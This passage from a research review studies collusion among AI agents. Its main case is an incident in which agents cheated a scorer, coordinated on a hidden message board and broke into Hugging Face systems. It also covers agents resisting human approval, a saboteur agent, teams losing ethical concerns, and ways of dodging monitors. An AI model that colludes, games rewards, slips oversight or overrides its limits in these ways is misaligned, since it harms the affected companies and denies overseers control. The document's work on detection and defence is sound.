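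The term arguably fits if the group includes the people the agents worked for. Agents that asked the board for permission, or reported a danger to it, sided with each other more than with OpenAI. But they wrote very little about hiding from people, and they mostly aimed their deceptions at the automated scorer.

Neither METR nor OpenAI reports testing whether agents on the board formed camps. METR traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so researchers could test for camps by building an agreement graph like the one Del Giudice and colleagues used for votes. They could also check whether agents followed members of their own team more than they followed other agents.

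### Impossible tasks, and agents that were already cheating

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. According to OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from these 198. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for any of the explanations, but part of the effect may come from how long the agents ran. An agent with an impossible exercise keeps searching after others have solved theirs and stopped, so it has more chances to find the board. OpenAI also reports that the agents driving the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Because stuck agents tended to run longer, we can't tell from the figure how much each factor contributed.

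Impossible exercises also don't explain why the agents attacked somebody else's systems instead of giving up. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service, even though the exercises are just as impossible there. So impossible exercises led to attacks only in combination with a persistent model and few restraints.

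Anderson points out that agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, a cautious reading of "tens of thousands", only 6% of them ever posted there. Of those that posted, 90% joined the attack, but they were an unusual group, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of ordinary agents would do the same.

Selection may also explain why nobody raised the alarm, since an agent that is cheating has a reason to keep quiet. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents on the board had set out to cheat on an exercise, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. Some of them also objected to the attack before they joined it.

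### Did training teach agents to work together?

OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to others and to communicate with them through an approved tool. It says the main model in the attack had been trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The company believes the unauthorised messages began when agents applied what they had learned about approved teamwork to settings where they were supposed to work alone. Anderson adds that training as subagents, which take orders from a coordinating agent, may have taught them to defer to other agents.

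This would explain several things that the exercises don't, such as why agents quickly accepted assignments and respected holds. One agent stopped because it thought it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

However, the agents may also have learned the behaviour directly. The model was in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. If messages helped agents get higher scores, training would have rewarded them for writing more, even if they had not been trained as a team. Anderson finds this possibility more worrying, because agents could then learn to collude in any training that rewards results.

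Researchers could separate the two by training one copy of a model with approved teamwork and another without it, keeping both away from any improvised board, and then giving both the same chance to leave messages. METR couldn't investigate the question because how the behaviour arose in training was outside its agreed scope.

A case from another company suggests that the behaviour isn't peculiar to OpenAI's methods. Anderson describes a UK AI Security Institute report of 4 August 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity test, the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances of the model also coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that agents in other test runs had created.

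In both cases, agents that were meant to be separate left things in a shared place, and other agents found and used them. The OpenAI agents went much further. Hundreds of them joined a common project, and some were appointed as recruiters. Anderson also regards the Mythos 5 case as less serious. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. If Anthropic doesn't, teamwork training would be a much weaker explanation.

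### Peer influence or a shared reaction?

Participation jumped from 20% to over 90% right after an agent had shown that the attack worked. The agents that joined may have been following leaders, but they may also have decided independently. They were hundreds of copies of one model, they all wanted information about the scorer, and they had just learned of a new way to get it. Each might have made the same decision even if it had believed it was the only one.

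The agents passed on information, such as a working method, but some may also have joined out of conformity, as agents did over simple choices in the laboratory. The remark about "peers doing it" and the agent that waited for a GO both suggest conformity. But these are selected quotations from the attackers' reasoning, and they don't show how many agents would have refused if they had been alone with the same information.

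Rerunning the agents could show whether seeing others take part influenced them to join. Researchers would restart saved agents from the moment before they joined and show half of them the original board. The other half would see the same technical information without any sign that other agents were using it. If far fewer joined in the second group, the example of the others mattered. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access to it either.

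The evidence fits a sequence of causes better than a single cause. Agents kept searching because their exercises were impossible, and the search led those already willing to cheat to the board. The board gave them abilities that they lacked alone. Teamwork training may have made them readier to accept each other's instructions. The least certain part is how much their peers' example influenced them.

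### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they start from. He gives three reasons. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they are more likely to form groups. Within a group, an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. And when people or accidents break up groups, the most persistent and secretive ones survive. He says the Hugging Face incident offers mixed evidence for this argument.

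The first reason depends on why agents get stuck. Suppose 1% of agents have an ambitious goal and get stuck 90% of the time, while the other 99% have ordinary tasks and get stuck 22% of the time, the share of unsolved exercises in ExploitGym. Then only about 4% of stuck agents are ambitious. If better models got stuck on just 1% of ordinary tasks, about 48% of stuck agents would be ambitious. Anderson expects the problem to grow in this way as models improve.

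But even a more capable model can't solve an exercise that has no solution. As long as agents receive broken tasks, many of those looking for help will have ordinary goals, as they did in this incident, where the first agent to leave a note in May was only trying to get a file.

Drift within a group can change the agents' goals or their methods. Here, the methods certainly became more ambitious. The agents began by asking for help on single exercises, moved on to a general way of cheating, and then collected credentials and computing resources that might be useful to everyone. OpenAI quotes an agent that noticed it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work instead of its exercise.

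Their final aim seems to have changed much less. The successor of PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's systems would give it control over the programs in the exercises. When the agents it had assigned found no connection between the two, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. An agent that had come to want power for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest, since access to Hugging Face was still expanding. But the successor's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

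The return of the message board after OpenAI had erased it gives some support to Anderson's third reason, about survival. But PHASEONE10841 did not know about the other board that was active on the same day. The model's tendency to create boards survived the rebuilding, and no existing group had to outlast its rivals. Anderson also assumes complete concealment, but the responders on 27 June had identified the first board.

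Later agents did inherit practices and tools from earlier ones. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and began signing their messages too. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model recovered keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Even after a group is broken up, later agents can use what it left behind without ever having exchanged messages with it.

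## Can collusion and factions be detected and prevented?

Researchers can detect some collusion in experiments, but each method misses certain kinds and can flag honest agents. A few remedies, such as hiding labels to prevent factions, have each worked well against a single problem. Testing agents one at a time is not enough, because a group can misbehave even if every member behaves well alone.

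### Agents that wait alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, for example if it prefers waiting for a person's approval to acting without it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are corrigible alone can be incorrigible as a group.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system can act immediately, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

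| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A earns 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is corrigible alone. But if B acts, A earns 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although each would earn 6 if both waited. The definition counts a group as incorrigible if it has one such equilibrium. The agents won't necessarily reach it. If A thinks B will act with probability p and otherwise wait, A expects to earn 4 − p by acting and 6 − 4p by waiting, so A acts only if p is above 2/3.

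In the paper's main model, agents can fail in the same way as the two rival nations even when they share a single payoff and differ only in their beliefs. In its example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can approve or stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, and would approve a campaign worth 0.48 only about 62% of the time.

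If the other campaign is off, an agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. When both agents are active, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without approval. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

These agents were close to the limit from the start. An agent alone waits if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

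where μ is the value it expects from its action, σ is its uncertainty about that value, and β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both at 1, the limit is 0.5. If the joint value of two actions is just the sum of their separate values, corrigible agents stay corrigible in a group of any size, because the others add the same amount whatever an agent does. But a small interaction can be enough to change this. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action passes the limit if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15.

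The model assumes that agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs. When payoffs are shared, it also assumes that the overseer is fallible, because an overseer who always picked the best option could do whatever the agent would have done, and the agent would lose nothing by waiting. The proof shows that group incorrigibility is possible, but not how often language models behave this way.

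### Teams that lose an ethical concern

Experiments on language models have found a similar gap between agents and groups. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a situation in which US agencies had penalised real companies. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender and a policy for treating sepsis.

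With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. They also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

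One request came from a bank that earned most from poorer customers who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products, but a team of agents proposed focusing on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

No agent in these teams had a secret aim, so this wasn't collusion. Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the transcripts. Agents with a narrow job, such as a financial projection, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one run of the news task, the team wrote in its documentation that it would minimise misinformation, but another agent's code ranked likely misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.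 This looks more like an uncaught mistake than a decision to pursue clicks.

The gap also depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancy and almost disappeared for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low even as a single agent. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or assume that the team will behave worse.

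### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

A group can also go wrong because a bad idea spreads through it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and the drive to spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to AI supremacy. In another test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. An automated search refined the ideas to make them spread better.

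Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. In the coding test, Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 agents did not. Models that resisted in one setting didn't always resist in another. When the message urged a specific action instead of a belief, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 still wasn't susceptible.

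The most effective defence was to add a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions. It made agents almost completely immune, even after the researchers refined the messages to get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded an agent carrying such an idea to remove it from its files.

Agents also passed the idea on more often if they had copied it into their standing instructions (55% of meetings) than if they had saved it in another file (17%). An idea keeps spreading if each carrier passes it to more than one new agent on average, which takes about two meetings with new agents at the first rate and six at the second. Preventing agents from rewriting their own instructions would therefore slow the spread, but might not stop it in a network where each agent meets many others.

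Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk from self-spreading ideas is real but currently limited. They found no evidence of them spreading very successfully on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Anderson suggests that the ideas used in such experiments may not resemble those that would spread in a real swarm. The Hugging Face attackers passed on working methods and useful files, and a warning about self-spreading ideas might not make an agent suspicious of a colleague's helpful code. A stronger warning might, but it could also make agents reject good advice. Testing warned agents on ordinary teamwork would show whether warnings have this effect.

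### Three ways to look for collusion

An operator can look at what agents write, what they achieve or whom they agree with.

| Method | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and reasoning | Tacit collusion, unseen channels and innocent-looking messages | Ordinary coordination, and plans that agents never carry out |
| Comparing results with a benchmark | Harm that the benchmark doesn't count | Lack of skill, bad luck or a wrong benchmark |
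| Mapping who agrees with whom | Partners that play different roles | Copies of one model, and agents that agree because they are right |

Reading agents' messages works best for detecting collusion when the agents plan openly, as the vending-machine cartels did, but works poorly when they rarely mention their plan, as in one of the environments that Rose and colleagues studied.

A monitor can also miss a plan if it reads each agent's record separately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude to divide a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anderson argues that monitoring agents individually fails against this method. A monitor that sees the whole group's work has a better chance of catching the plan, but must read far more.

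The choice of monitor also matters. In METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, since copies of one model may fail in the same circumstances. This is sensible, but models from different companies can also share weaknesses.

Comparing results with a benchmark can reveal collusion that agents never mention. *Colosseum* does this by measuring regret, on tasks that suit the method unusually well. The method requires an explicit goal, an easy way to calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently, and results that don't depend on a long chain of earlier actions. Real software projects seldom have all three. If the best possible result is unknown, auditors can compare against a normal run instead. But if agents already collude in normal runs,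 that reference includes the harm the auditors want to find.

For prices, the benchmark is what sellers would charge if they were competing, which depends on their costs and on demand. An outsider often has to estimate both. If the cost estimate is too low, an honest seller's prices look like collusion.

Mapping agreement can find factions without any knowledge of the right answer, as Del Giudice and colleagues did with votes. The map needs a baseline, however. If two agents independently choose the more popular option 80% of the time, they will agree in

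0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of cases without any contact. A pair of agents that agrees 68% of the time is therefore not suspicious. The map can also miss agents that collude by doing different things. Two couriers that split a town between them would never choose the same street. It also requires knowing who sent what, which was often uncertain on the Hugging Face attackers' message board.

False alarms matter most when collusion is rare. Suppose one group in 1,000 colludes, and a detector catches 90% of colluding groups but also flags 2% of honest ones. It will flag about 20 honest groups for every colluding one, so only about 4% of its alarms will be correct. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates must also raise an alarm, about 67% of joint alarms will be correct, but the pair will catch only 81% of colluding groups.

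This improvement depends on the detectors making independent mistakes. The mistakes of two monitors that read the same messages often aren't independent. A monitor that reads messages and one that measures results are more likely to make independent mistakes, but requiring both to raise an alarm would miss hidden collusion and plans that agents haven't acted on yet. An operator could instead investigate after a single alarm, and stop the agents only if other evidence supports the alarm or the possible harm is severe.

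### How a team handles a disloyal member

Detection helps only if someone acts on it. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* tested whether a team of agents could protect its own work. Six agents running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had to simulate three kinds of random network and write a scientific report. One coordinated the others, three ran simulations, one analysed the results and one audited the work.

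In six runs, one agent received secret instructions that presented five distortions of the data and report as essential scientific standards. The experimenter had to disguise the sabotage because the agent refused direct instructions to commit fraud. Another five runs had no saboteur.

The outcome depended on the saboteur's job. When it ran a simulation, the other agents could compare its data with what they expected. In one such run, the auditor found the distortion in the code before the saboteur produced any data. The coordinator demanded a correction, the saboteur refused, and the team submitted an incomplete study rather than use the false results. In another run, the coordinator and the saboteur wrote programs that kept overwriting each other's work.

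When the saboteur did the analysis, the raw data looked fine and the team was easier to fool. The auditor noticed an unexplained change to the numbers but accepted it once the saboteur documented it. The saboteur did the most damage when it was the auditor. It used its authority to alter the other agents' code at least six times, and the corrupted data was still there at the end.

Six runs with one model on one task are too few to say which job is most dangerous in general. The auditor may have focused on documentation because its instructions encouraged this. Still, the runs suggest that an operator should check conclusions by recalculating them independently, and that no team member should be able to approve the team's work alone. The saboteur also acted alone. Two disloyal agents, one doing the analysis and one auditing it, would probably be much harder to catch.

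### Do labels, mixed teams and isolation make a difference?

Hiding identity labels is the remedy for factions with the best experimental support. In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, factions along family lines disappeared without the labels. The remedy is easy to apply because operators can keep the labels in their own records and hide them from the agents. But it won't help if agents reveal their identities in messages, and it doesn't address splits that come from different evidence, like those in the flag game.

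Mixing models is less reliable. Vending-machine agents from different companies still formed cartels, and a mixed team could split along model lines if its agents can see each other's model names. Mixing may work better against the spread of ideas. If half the agents an idea reaches are immune, the chance of passing it on in a random meeting falls from 55% to about 28%, so a carrier has to meet about four agents instead of two for the idea to keep spreading. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, one model blocked an alliance by refusing to join, but only because the others kept inviting it.

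Isolating agents removes the easiest way to collude, but the isolation has to cover everything they share, including servers like the one that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Clearing an agent's conversation isn't enough if its files remain. Partial isolation can still help. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding test, ideas spread much less when they could reach most of the team only through one other agent. But isolation also makes it harder for agents to combine what they know, which was already a problem in Anthropic's hidden-profile test.

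Limits on group size have different effects on different problems.

| Problem | What happens in a larger group |
|---|---|
| Price collusion in the repeated game | Harder to sustain, because each seller gains more by undercutting |
| Unanimity among agents without memory | Less likely above a critical size |
| Conventions among agents with memory | The outcome becomes more predictable |
| Lower ethics scores in software teams | Already present with two agents |

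In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, a single Opus 4.1 agent scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored about 0.75 to 0.85. With Opus 4.5, the scores fell further as teams grew. An operator who halves a team without knowing which problem it has could make price collusion easier.

### Would agents report each other?

Some of the Hugging Face attackers considered telling a human but saw no way to do so. A clear way to reach a person would remove that obstacle. It should probably bypass an agent's teammates, because in Shen and colleagues' teams, other agents cut off those that objected. Reporting to a coordinator isn't always safe either, since some of the Hugging Face attackers were coordinators.

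There is little evidence about how often agents would use such a route to report others. The models that protected a peer from shutdown might also hesitate to report one, and agents that are also cheating would risk exposing themselves. Promising agents that reporting won't lower their own scores could help, but they might then report others to excuse their own failures.

An experiment could place agents in a group that is breaking a rule and give some of them no reporting tool, some a tool, and some the tool plus a promise that reporting won't lower their score. Running the same test in honest groups would measure how often agents make false reports. The experiment should also record how quickly people respond, because a report that nobody reads for two days would not have stopped an attack that unfolded in hours.

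### Changing incentives and training

Operators can sometimes remove the reason to collude. Removing impossible exercises, like those that led agents to the OpenAI message board, and letting agents report broken tasks without penalty should make them less likely to seek outside help. Operators can also avoid rewarding only the most profitable agent, since that can give agents a reason to deceive each other.

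Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the value of one agent's action depends as little as possible on what the others do, or rewarding agents for waiting together. Both ideas follow from their model, but they haven't tested either on language models. The first also limits teamwork, since teams are often useful because their members' contributions depend on each other.

Training can change how agents behave, but the effects are hard to predict, as the return of cartels with Claude Fable 5 showed. Anderson warns that penalising collusion directly, by training against a monitor, may teach agents to hide it if it still earns a high reward. One precaution is to keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check whether collusion has really declined.

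### Cooperation without obedience to the group

Training agents to work well together may make them too ready to follow a bad group, while training them to resist others may make them hostile or stubborn. Anderson distinguishes three kinds of training, each with its own risk. Agents trained only to cooperate may abandon their task for one the group assigns. If each agent's reward depends on its apparent contribution, agents may exaggerate what they did or hide useful work so others can't claim it. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit each other, and those that resist manipulation may also resist human correction.

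The evidence for the first risk comes mainly from the Hugging Face attack, where teamwork training may have made agents more likely to follow each other. The second risk rests on Anderson's argument, which is a prediction. Anthropic's vending-machine agents illustrate the third risk, because the training that Anthropic blamed for their cartels also helped them earn money.

An agent that is better at judging requests can avoid part of this trade-off. Suppose 5% of requests from other agents are harmful, a good request is worth 1 and a harmful one costs 50. An agent that accepts everything averages 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55 per request. One that refuses everything gets 0. An agent that recognises 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones averages

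0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.61.

Mythos 5's results in Anthropic's tests of trust suggest that such judgement is possible, but a group urging an agent to break a rule would be a harder test. Companies could measure this judgement by giving each new model the same set of legitimate and improper requests from peers and reporting how many of each it accepts.

### What competition law treats as an agreement

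When agents set prices for competing firms, antitrust law is another safeguard. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not high prices in themselves. Competitors may watch each other and independently charge the same high price, even if each expects the others to follow. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. To prove a cartel, a plaintiff needs evidence of an agreement beyond the matching prices, such as messages between the firms or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

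Firms can also agree through an intermediary. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each competitor deals with the same company, such as a software supplier, and understands that the others will take part. Two US cases from 2025 show why it matters what data the software uses.

RealPage makes software that recommends rents. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data and used its recommendations to align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and could train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data was at least 12 months old. The settlement needed a court's approval.

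The second case involved hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used pricing software from Cendyn. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by hotel guests, holding that competing hotels don't restrain trade merely by buying licences for the same software. The guests hadn't alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another, and the hotels could reject the software's recommendations.

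Two states have passed stricter laws. California's, in force since January 2026, covers pricing programs that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the program's prices. It also makes it harder to get a lawsuit dismissed early. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. A landlord can break it by knowingly or recklessly following a program that coordinates rents among landlords, even without contacting the others. RealPage challenged this law on free-speech grounds in November 2025. The settlement and the challenge were pending at the end of 2025, and later rulings may have changed their status.

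If real firms had used these agents, the rules would apply very differently to each experiment. The emails in which vending-machine agents proposed and accepted a price would be strong evidence of an agreement. A court might hold a firm responsible even if it never told its agent to make an agreement, because the firm chose the agent and let it set prices. The GPT-4 agents reached high prices without communicating. That looks more like conscious parallelism, which is lawful under the Sherman Act. California's definition could cover a language model that several firms use to set prices based on competitors' prices, but a violation would still require an agreement or coercion.

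Competition law is also little help when the colluding agents all work for one company, because the company hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor. It has to rely on its own checks and on other laws, such as those against hacking or fraud.
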